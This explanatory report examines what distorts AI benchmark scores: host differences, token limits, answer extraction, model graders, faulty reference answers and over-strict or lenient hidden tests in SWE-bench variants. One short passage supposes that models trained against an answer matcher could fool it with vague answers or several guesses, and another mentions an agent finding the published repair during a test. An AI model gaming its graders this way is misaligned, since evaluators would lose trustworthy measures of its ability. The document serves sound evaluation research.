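Anyone can download an open model, but many evaluators pay a hosting company to run it. Epoch AI found that the choice of host caused more variation in scores than any other part of model access. Scores for gpt-oss-120b differed widely between hosts soon after its release in August 2025. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, highlighted results from Artificial Analysis, which had run AIME 2025 on each host 32 times. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon Bedrock scored 10% below the leading host on AIME and 6.3 points below it on GPQA Diamond. After 32 runs, random variation in the AIME score is only a little over 1 point, too little to explain a gap of that size.

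Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and examined the errors. Some hosts returned empty or incomplete answers. Others stopped the model at a lower token limit than they advertised, even when the evaluator had requested a higher one. On Amazon Bedrock, gpt-oss-120b scored the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model. Some hosts also refused requests when traffic was heavy. Epoch AI counted these as wrong answers after three retries. This exaggerates the effect compared with its published scores, for which it reruns failed requests. These faults affected newer models more than established ones, and evaluators are in the greatest hurry to test new models.

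A model's score can even depend on which interface a program uses to reach the same service. Epoch AI cites a report from the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench, a customer-service test, through the company's own interface than through the standard one most hosts support.

Because comparing hosts with each other does not show which score is right, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the official weights of three models on its own machines, following the developers' instructions. It used these results as a reference, and in August began publishing each host's accuracy as a percentage of it. The comparison averages three tests of tool use, expert-level questions and long documents. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. On GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest token limits scored half the reference or less on the expert-level questions. Some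 hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool-use test, compared with 37% for the reference, because they handled the model's requests to use tools differently.

Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 15 hosts in late 2026. Ten of them scored between 97% and 104% of the reference score, and the other five scored below 97%.

| Host | Accuracy relative to reference | Cost per task |
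|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | $0.35 |
| CoreWeave | 100% | $0.07 |
| Microsoft Azure | 97% | $0.35 |
| Cerebras | 92% | $0.76 |
| Groq | 90% | $0.32 |
| Together AI | 81% | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | 78% | $0.21 |

An evaluator using Google Vertex would have paid three times as much as one using CoreWeave and reported a score about a fifth lower. Amazon Bedrock had been among the weakest hosts in August 2025 but now had the highest score, so results like these go out of date quickly.

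A host can also change what it runs without telling anyone. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers replaced a model's weights while keeping its name. Services that pass requests on to several hosts could also supply versions of a model compressed to different degrees under one name. A score for an open model therefore needs the host and date beside it, and preferably a check against a copy the evaluator runs.

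### Token limits as part of the test

Evaluators have to set some limit on how much a model may write. A model that reaches it has usually given no final answer, and the question counts as wrong even if the reasoning was going well. For a model that does not know the limit, the score at limit L is

A(L) = P(the answer is correct and takes no more than L tokens)

Raising L can only raise this score or leave it unchanged, because it does not affect answers that were already complete.

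Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the token limit for three reasoning models and found that lower limits reduced accuracy, by amounts that depended on the model and the benchmark. Almost none of the answers that came close to the study's usual limit of 32,768 tokens were correct. Long answers that ended well before the limit were also wrong more often than short ones. Harder problems probably take longer and fail more often, so the length did not necessarily cause the errors. Most of the published scores they re-examined came from tests with the same limit, but the developers of Oat-Zero and LIMR had allowed only about 3,000 tokens.

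The ranking of two models can change with the token limit. Suppose model X solves 60% of the questions and never needs more than 8,000 tokens for a correct answer. Model Y can solve 80%, but only half of its correct answers fit within 8,000 tokens. X then leads 60% to 40% at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but Y leads once the limit is high enough to fit all its correct answers.

| Token limit | Model X | Model Y |
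|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 60% | 40% |
| 32,000 | 60% | 65% |
| 128,000 | 60% | 80% |

These figures are invented, but the output of real models does vary this much in length. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 produced an average of 43,000 tokens per task in its Intelligence Index, of which 37,000 were reasoning. Kimi K2.6 produced 35,000, GLM-5.1 produced 26,000 and MiniMax-M3 produced 24,000. These are totals for a whole task, which may involve many separate responses, but a limit of 30,000 tokens per task would hurt GLM-5.2 more than MiniMax-M3. That may be why GLM-5.2's scores fell so much on the hosts with the strictest limits.

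Unlike a token limit, a reasoning-effort setting changes what the model writes from the start. More effort usually helps, and Artificial Analysis found that hosts with scores below the reference generally produced fewer tokens. However, Kapoor and colleagues ran agents on nine benchmarks, testing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini at two levels of reasoning each, and found that the higher level reduced accuracy in most of the comparisons. All three are 2025 models working as agents, so the result may not carry over to newer models or to written mathematics. Even so, the highest setting is not automatically the fairest.

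Accounting for price changes the ranking again, because tokens from one model can cost far more than tokens from another. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash and $75 from Claude Opus 4.1. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, Kapoor and colleagues measured 30% for GPT-5 and 27% for o4-mini, which cost about a fifth as much. GPT-5 ranks higher if spending is unlimited, but on a fixed budget o4-mini could attempt about five times as many tasks, or attempt each task five times. Those repeated attempts would be worth more than three points if someone could tell which had succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against cost and mark the agents that no other agent beats on both.

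### Who can afford to repeat a benchmark

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs with nine models, or roughly $1.84 per run. Costs in 2026 are similar for strong models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the average cost per task in its index in July was $0.94 for Kimi K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8.

At these prices, one pass through a benchmark is affordable, but repeating it to reduce noise gets expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues' formula requires nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified. For two agents, that is 9,000 attempts, or about $16,600 at $1.84 each. Detecting a 1-point difference would cost about $66,000, more than Kapoor and colleagues spent on their whole study. The same 9,000 attempts would cost $360 at the $0.04 per task that Artificial Analysis reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro in June.

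Mathematics tests are cheaper because they are short. Running AIME 64 times produces 1,920 answers. If each answer takes 20,000 tokens, the total is 38 million tokens, which would have cost about $15 at Gemini 2.0 Flash's 2025 price and $2,900 at Claude Opus 4.1's.

A university group can therefore repeat a mathematics test many times, and can repeat an agentic test if the model is cheap. For the most expensive models, mostly just the developers and well-funded evaluators can afford to repeat agentic tests. Epoch AI says that GPQA Diamond results are usually averaged over 8 to 32 runs, but it used only four per host in its comparison to save money. OpenRouter, which sells access to many hosts, donated the credits for the tests on its platform. Epoch AI adds that finding a reliable host takes a lot of trial and error, which especially holds back academics and hobbyists.

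## Extracting and grading a final answer

Once a model has finished its response, software has to grade it. For a mathematics question, the software usually finds the final answer in the text, converts it to a standard form, tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer, and records it as right or wrong. A mistake at any step can change the score, even though the model's response is the same.

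### Comparing an answer with the reference

Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and the reference answer is 1/2. Three models answer `1/2`, `0.5` and `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX typesetting code for the same fraction. A program that compares the answers character by character accepts only `1/2`. A symbolic comparison accepts all three because it converts each answer into a mathematical expression, subtracts the reference answer and checks whether the result simplifies to zero.

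Symbolic comparison fails if the model writes "heads and tails are equally likely", because there is no expression to convert. It can also fail on rounded answers, such as 0.333333 when the reference answer is 1/3, because the difference is not zero. A program can accept small differences, but someone has to choose the largest difference it will accept.

Some graders compare the form of two expressions and can miss that they are equal, even when the algebra is simple. PHYBench, a set of physics problems, uses a score based on how many edits would turn one expression into the other. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the tension in a rope tied around three balls that support a fourth. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the reference answer was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's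 answer by √6 shows that the two are equal, but PHYBench's grader gave the model's answer zero.

Benchmark makers can avoid some of these problems by controlling the form of the answer. In FrontierMath, for example, the model submits a Python function, so there is nothing to extract. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, many of which have a formula as their answer. They gave the models values for the quantities in each formula and asked for the resulting number. They didn't use a language model to compare formulas because it would add another source of error. Even so, two questions left a convention open, and they had to accept more than one answer.

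### Answers that software misses

Extraction errors can be large enough to change a ranking. Until early 2025, the Open LLM Leaderboard tested models on 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH. A response had to end with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists correct answers that the leaderboard's software missed because they were worded differently, such as 1/9 introduced by "So it's". The software also made errors at later steps, such as converting the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the number 0 and treating "k = 1" as different from 1.

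Hugging Face switched to a more flexible program, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 models. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or about 61 problems. DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a LaTeX box, which the old software could not extract, and their scores almost tripled. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. The prompt had included five examples of the required ending, so the old scores partly measured whether a model copied a format, which is not what people expect from a mathematics score.

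A letter from A to D should be easier to extract than a formula. To test this, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had four people read 1,000 responses to multiple-choice questions and record the option chosen in each. The responses came from eight small models, mostly from 2024. The table compares three automatic methods with the human readers. Pattern matching searches the text for phrases such as "The answer is C", and xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers. The figures are Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

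| Method | Question only | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed answer format | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Most probable letter | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Both extraction methods did worst when the models reasoned step by step, which is now the usual way to test them. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected part of MMLU, pattern matching found no answer in 8.2% of these responses, though some may not have contained one because the models could write only 512 tokens. The missed answers hid the benefit of reasoning. With pattern matching, average accuracy was 57.6% when models reasoned and 57.7% when they answered in a fixed format. With xFinder, the figures were 60.3% and 58.0%.

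xFinder made different mistakes. One response reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then ended with "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers recorded no valid answer for contradictions like this. Molfese and colleagues created 1,000 similar responses, and the larger version of xFinder rejected only 1.9% of them. Whether this is an error depends on the marking rules. If only the final answer counts, then B is the right letter to extract.

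Ambiguous responses that did not settle on any option caused a more serious problem. When Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder one kind of ambiguous response to ARC questions, it still returned a letter 67.6% of the time, and 82.3% of those letters were correct. More than half of these responses would therefore have been marked correct, because xFinder had in effect answered the questions itself. Molfese and colleagues wrote these responses to provoke the problem, so it is probably much rarer in ordinary tests.

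### Using a model to compare answers

Language models can also compare answers written in words. In answer matching, the grading model receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and determines whether the response is equivalent to the reference. Without a reference answer, the grading model has to determine whether the response is correct on its own.

Chandak and colleagues measured how well different methods agree with the true marks, using a statistic called Scott's pi:

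π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of responses on which two graders agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If r is the share of responses each grader marks correct, averaged over the two graders, then Pₑ = r² + (1 − r)². Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and a useless grader marks everything correct. The grader agrees with the true marks 70% of the time, but r is 0.85, so Pₑ is 0.745 and π is −0.18. If both graders mark about half the responses correct, a π of 0.97 means they agree on 98.5% of responses, and a π of 0.72 means they agree on 86%.

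Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest MATH problems and used Math-Verify's marks for its free answers as the truth.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
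| Multiple choice, most probable full option | 0.07 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model that had the reference answer graded better than a 671-billion-parameter model that didn't. Comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem. The multiple-choice figures are not quite comparable with the others, because they come from separate attempts at the questions. A model that solves a problem on one attempt and fails on the next would lower π even if both attempts were marked correctly. But chance doesn't explain why, in 85% of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice, the model was right with options and wrong without them.

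Two grading methods can give similar overall scores and still disagree about many of the individual answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% when it judged each option separately and 52% under answer matching, but agreement between the two methods, measured by π, was only 0.43.

For answers in words, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses from MMLU-Pro and another 800 from GPQA Diamond. They kept only questions that made sense without the answer options and had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. On these questions, recent models that compared each response with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged responses without the reference answer did worse. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini graded this way, more than 80% of their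 errors came from accepting wrong answers.

The human graders also relied on the reference answers, since hardly anyone could judge answers in so many subjects without them. The experiment therefore shows that models can compare answers with a reference about as well as people can, but it would not reveal whether a reference was wrong.

Answer matching also changed the rankings of the 17 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while Gemma 3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Using a different matcher did not change the rankings significantly.

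The instructions given to a matcher also affect the marks. Chandak and colleagues told theirs to accept numbers within 1% of the reference answer. That tolerance is sensible for a measurement in physics, but on the pencil question, where the answer is 417, it would accept any whole number from 413 to 421, so a model could get the last digit wrong and still receive full marks.

Answer matching does not work well for questions with several correct answers. If a question asks for a prime number between 100 and 110 and the reference answer is 101, a matcher that follows its instructions will reject 103. A simple program could confirm that 103 is prime. If there are only a few correct answers, benchmark makers can list them all.

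Models may also learn to fool a matcher, for instance by giving a vague answer or listing several guesses. Chandak and colleagues did not test this. Developers have a strong incentive to raise their scores, and a matcher's good agreement on honest responses may not hold once a model has been trained against it. The researchers suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that an unusually high score from answer matching alone would look suspicious.

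### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect matcher will mark a correct response wrong if the reference answer is wrong. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse audited 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the rest were open to interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question when the exam was put together. The exam's makers later checked questions in these subjects themselves and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%.

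The makers had chosen questions that leading models got wrong, which tends to increase the share of wrong reference answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model solves 80% of the other 950. If the makers keep only the questions that the model appears to fail, they keep 190 sound ones and nearly all 50 faulty ones, because correct answers to the faulty ones are marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

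FrontierMath had more careful reviews, but many errors still got through. Epoch AI had estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the June update addressed errors in 42%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Problems that take an expert days to solve are also hard to check, and strong models may have made a thorough check practical for the first time.

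Ansari and colleagues had physicists audit six physics benchmarks to find out why models appeared to fail. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt.

| Benchmark | Faulty question or reference answer | Grading error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
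| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |

The model was at fault in only 19 of these 308 cases. In one of the 19, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. Many faulty questions left out something the solver needed. For example, a CritPt question about the energy of a magnetic system did not specify which of two conventions to use, and the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four.

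After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and from 26.5% to 90.2% on PHYBench. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because the physicists did not check for faults in the questions the model had got right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model earned nothing on 86 of the 202 questions that were later removed, and removing them would by itself raise the score from 47.3% to about 82%. The new score therefore depends on whether the physicists were right to reject those questions.

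The score on CritPt also rose sharply, but the cause is less certain. Artificial Analysis had measured 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues measured 82.6% on 56 of them before repairing any questions, and 87.5% on the 54 they kept. They attribute most of the gap to differences in grading, but they could not check individual marks because they used their own solutions and did not have the official reference answers.

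Chandra and colleagues found wrong reference answers in their own physics problems. GPT-6 Astra's answers to several of the 50 problems seemed wrong at first. When the experts who had contributed those problems rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. No other model solved the remaining problem, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

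### Why key errors matter more near 100%

If a share e of the reference answers is wrong, and a model never happens to give the same wrong answers, its recorded score is

recorded score = A × (1 − e)

where A is its true accuracy. With 5% of the answers wrong, the effect is as follows.

| True accuracy | Recorded score | Share of recorded failures caused by wrong reference answers |
|---|---|---|
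| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, the errors matter little for a model that solves half the questions, but they cause most of the recorded failures for one that solves 99%. They also limit scores to 95% and make strong models look more alike. A model with 97% accuracy makes three times as many mistakes as one with 99%, but their recorded failure rates would be 7.9% and 6.0%.

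High scores make grading errors easier to find because there are fewer failures to recheck. Experts could recheck every failure by Astra on a 50-problem test, but for a weak model on a large benchmark they would have to go through hundreds of genuine mistakes. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the reference may be wrong, though the models may share a mistake.

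### Written proofs

Answer matching doesn't work for proofs, because two valid proofs of a theorem may have no steps in common. The grader has to check the argument itself. Mathematicians can do this, but it is slow, and results are hard to compare when developers grade their own models. xAI did this with its model's answers to the USAMO, an American competition that requires written proofs. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* criticized the results as hard to compare, since xAI's grading wasn't very transparent.

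Grading proofs with a language model is closer to grading without a reference answer, because even a model that has a sample proof must decide whether a different argument also works. In Chandak and colleagues' tests, judges without a reference mostly made mistakes by accepting wrong answers, and a judge could easily accept a proof with one bad step in the same way. Qwen models were also about as poor at judging options separately as at producing answers. If that carries over to proofs, a grader may need to be nearly as capable as the model it grades. But those tests used short answers, so they are only indirect evidence.

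With a proof checker such as Lean, no human or language model has to judge the argument. The model being tested writes its proof in a formal language, and the checker verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement is proved, however long or unfamiliar the argument is. This has worked for very hard problems, such as the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, for which OpenAI released a solution and a formal proof in September 2026.

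Someone still has to translate the problem into Lean, and the checker can't verify that the translation matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The ordinary rule that a − b + b = a then fails, because 3 − 5 + 5 gives 5 instead of 3. If a translation has a mistake like this, a model could disprove the formal statement in a few lines without solving the intended problem.

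Tests built on unsolved problems therefore depend on careful translation and on specialists to choose the problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected the 68 problems in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A proof checker also cannot determine whether a result is new or important. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a two-stage check for a separate collection of open problems. A program tests each proposed solution, and Epoch AI adds it to the main chart only after a mathematician confirms it.

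## Grading code with hidden tests

Two programs can do the same job without sharing a line of code, so comparing a model's code with a reference solution is a poor way to tell whether it works. Evaluators instead run the code against tests hidden from the model and count the task as solved if every test passes. This grading needs no human or language model, but its accuracy depends on the tests. Programmers wrote the tests in SWE-bench while fixing their own software, not for use in a benchmark.

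### How a repaired bug becomes a task

Many software projects keep a public record of their repairs on the website GitHub. A user describes a problem in an issue, and a programmer responds with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, often with new tests. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and selected the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each repair and kept only the pull requests with at least one test that failed before and passed after, which left 2,294 tasks.

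For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the repair, about 438,000 lines on average. It returns a patch, which is a list of lines to add, remove or change. The original repairs changed 33 lines on average. The harness applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests, which failed on the old code and passed after the original repair, check whether the patch fixes the reported problem.
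- Regression tests, which passed both before and after, check whether the patch breaks anything else. The median task has 51 of them.

A patch that fails a single test in either set earns nothing.

A fail-to-pass test fails on the old version of a program and passes on the version with the original repair. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this doesn't establish how the test will treat a different repair. A programmer who has just fixed a bug may write a test that calls a function added by the fix or checks the exact wording of a new error message, and someone else's repair might have neither. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, in which 45 were written differently from the developers' own, and some changed a different part of the program.

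Hidden tests can fail correct code (false rejection), usually because a test is too strict, or pass wrong code (false acceptance), usually because the tests check too little. The same task can have both problems if its tests require a particular function name and include no unusual inputs.

### A function name the task never mentions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of false rejection involving Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

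The programmer who fixed this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name but the issue doesn't mention. A model could write the same logic inside an existing function and produce exactly the diagram the user wanted, but its patch would still fail. When the harness loads the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an error before any of the tests in that file run.

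Tests can also check for behavior that the task description doesn't mention. One SWE-bench task is based on a pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three issues with the same function. The task describes one of these issues, but its tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the described issue will fail.

This kind of fault also occurs outside SWE-bench. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, describes a task in which a program's help text leaves out one of its options. In that task, a patch that added the option to the printed text scored zero because the test required the function to return the text as well as print it.

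### Two rounds of screening

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. One task required a deprecation warning to match the exact wording that the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer found a serious problem, which removed 68.3%, and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

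GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the 138, checked for unrequested behaviour in 18.8%, and had other problems in 5.1%.

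The 59.4% figure does not apply to Verified as a whole, because choosing tasks that a strong model fails raises the share of faulty ones, as with Humanity's Last Exam. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which would be the overall rate if the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't audit were all sound.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, did examine all 500. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests and decide whether every reasonable correct repair would pass. A task was flagged as too strict only when both models rated it so. On tasks that earlier evidence had already sorted into strict and fair, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. (Correcting for both error rates gives about 23% again, though Aggarwal and Hu measured those rates on clear cases, and borderline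 tasks are harder to judge.)

The 30 best agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks were also harder, judging by developers' estimates of how long each repair would take. But the gap was more than 50 points at every difficulty level, so difficulty alone can't explain it.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI built a harder successor, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), with 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. The repairs are larger, averaging 107 lines across four files. Scale AI tried to prevent false rejection by giving the model a list of requirements for each task and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions and classes to create. In the Pylint example, those names would have included `get_annotation`.

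GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to correct solutions that the tests would otherwise have rejected. Some of the difference is probably because a list of requirements also tells the model what to build.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited the tasks in much the same way as Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers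 reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

Both percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, so they are not comparable with the 59.4% from the earlier audit. Both may be too low, because nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

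An independent audit of 100 random Pro tasks found that lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, people should be able to register for a web forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The audit relied on Claude's reading of each task, so its details need checking. Its emphasis may differ from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI studied failed attempts, which tends to reveal overly strict tests. Lenient tests let incorrect patches pass, so the problems they cause are found among successful attempts.

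Datacurve, a startup that sells training data for AI models, tried to measure both errors in an audit it published in May 2026 to promote a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model decide whether each patch really worked.

| Benchmark | Correct code rejected | Wrong code accepted |
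|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Besides the commercial interest, the evidence has two weaknesses. The judge could be wrong, and the 900 attempts per benchmark came from only 30 tasks, so one faulty test is likely to misjudge many attempts. However, *SWEPatchTest* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its own audit of test quality kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 461 of Pro's 731.

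### How wrong verdicts change scores

If A is the true share of tasks a model solves, r is the share of its correct patches that the tests reject, and a is the share of its wrong patches that they accept, then

recorded score = A × (1 − r) + (1 − A) × a

It isn't clear that Datacurve's percentages are r and a. If 24% and 8.5% are both shares of all attempts, they add up to 32.5%, which fits VentureBeat's report that about a third of all verdicts were wrong, and the true average score was 15.5 points above the recorded one. If they are r and a, meaning shares of correct and of wrong patches respectively, the overall error rate must lie between 8.5% and 24%. Wu and colleagues warn against pooling error rates that have different denominators, and here the denominator matters even for a single audit. The table shows what would happen if the percentages are r and a.

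| True score | Recorded, with SWE-bench Pro's error rates | Recorded, with DeepSWE's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 42.3% | 49.6% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| 100% | 76.0% | 98.9% |

With Pro's rates, the two errors cancel at a true score of about 26%. Weaker models score too high and stronger ones too low.

If the error rates were the same for every model, even a perfect one would score only 76%. OpenAI reports a best score of 80.3% on the public tasks, so the rates must differ between models. If a model names its functions as the original programmers did, or reproduces their repair from its training data, the tests will reject fewer of its correct patches. The same is true of an agent that finds the published repair during the test.

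If r and a were the same for all models, the ranking would stay the same. Every gap would be multiplied by 1 − r − a, which is 0.675 with Pro's rates, so a true lead of 10 points would show up as 6.75 and be harder to tell from noise. The ranking can change when the rates differ. Suppose model X truly solves 70% of the tasks and model Y 65%, and the tests accept 8.5% of the wrong patches from each. If the tests reject 24% of X's correct patches, X scores 55.8%. Y scores higher than X if the tests reject fewer than about 19% of Y's correct patches. At 10%, Y scores 61.5% and appears clearly better.

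Averaging repeated runs doesn't help with this, because a test that imports `get_annotation` will fail the same correct patch every time.

### Regrading the same patches

Aggarwal and Hu checked how much strict tests matter by loosening them. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests of the flagged tasks so that they no longer enforced details the description left open. The new tests still had to fail on the old code and pass on the original repair. Aggarwal and Hu then ran them on 2,186 patches from the 30 best agents on Verified. All of these patches had passed the regression tests but failed at least one fail-to-pass test, and 61% of them passed the loosened tests.

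One of these tasks again involves Pylint. The issue is a request for the program to stop storing data in a certain folder and follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The original test instead requires the folder for temporary cache files. None of the 30 agents had solved this task, but all 30 of their patches passed the loosened test.

A loosened test may also let wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu made Claude Opus 5.5 loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected patches passed. When the model was free to decline, it changed none of those tests, while the same instructions still let 49% of the patches pass on the flagged tasks. This is good evidence that the flags reflect a real difference between the tasks, though the model was also one of the two judges, so its decisions were not fully independent of the flags. If every patch that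 passed the loosened tests were correct, each agent would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 agents would change rank, by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write faulty patches that still passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. The 30 best agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests on SWE-bench Verified, and 2,184 of these, about 20%, failed the stronger tests. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and another 35 fixed the main problem but missed related cases.

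Some of these rejections are debatable. One task asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The original repair converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out that step and passed the original tests, which used only text passwords, but failed when Yu and colleagues added a test with a numeric password. Whether the task includes handling numeric passwords depends on how much a programmer should infer from the issue. The researchers also found that their new tests were too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected them.

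Both studies regraded the same agent, which combines a scaffold called TRAE with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model. Its original score was 78.8%, or 394 tasks.

| Tests | Tasks solved | Score | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (Yu and colleagues) | 311 | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| Original | 394 | 78.8% | |
| Loosened (Aggarwal and Hu) | 439 | 87.8% | 3rd to 1st |

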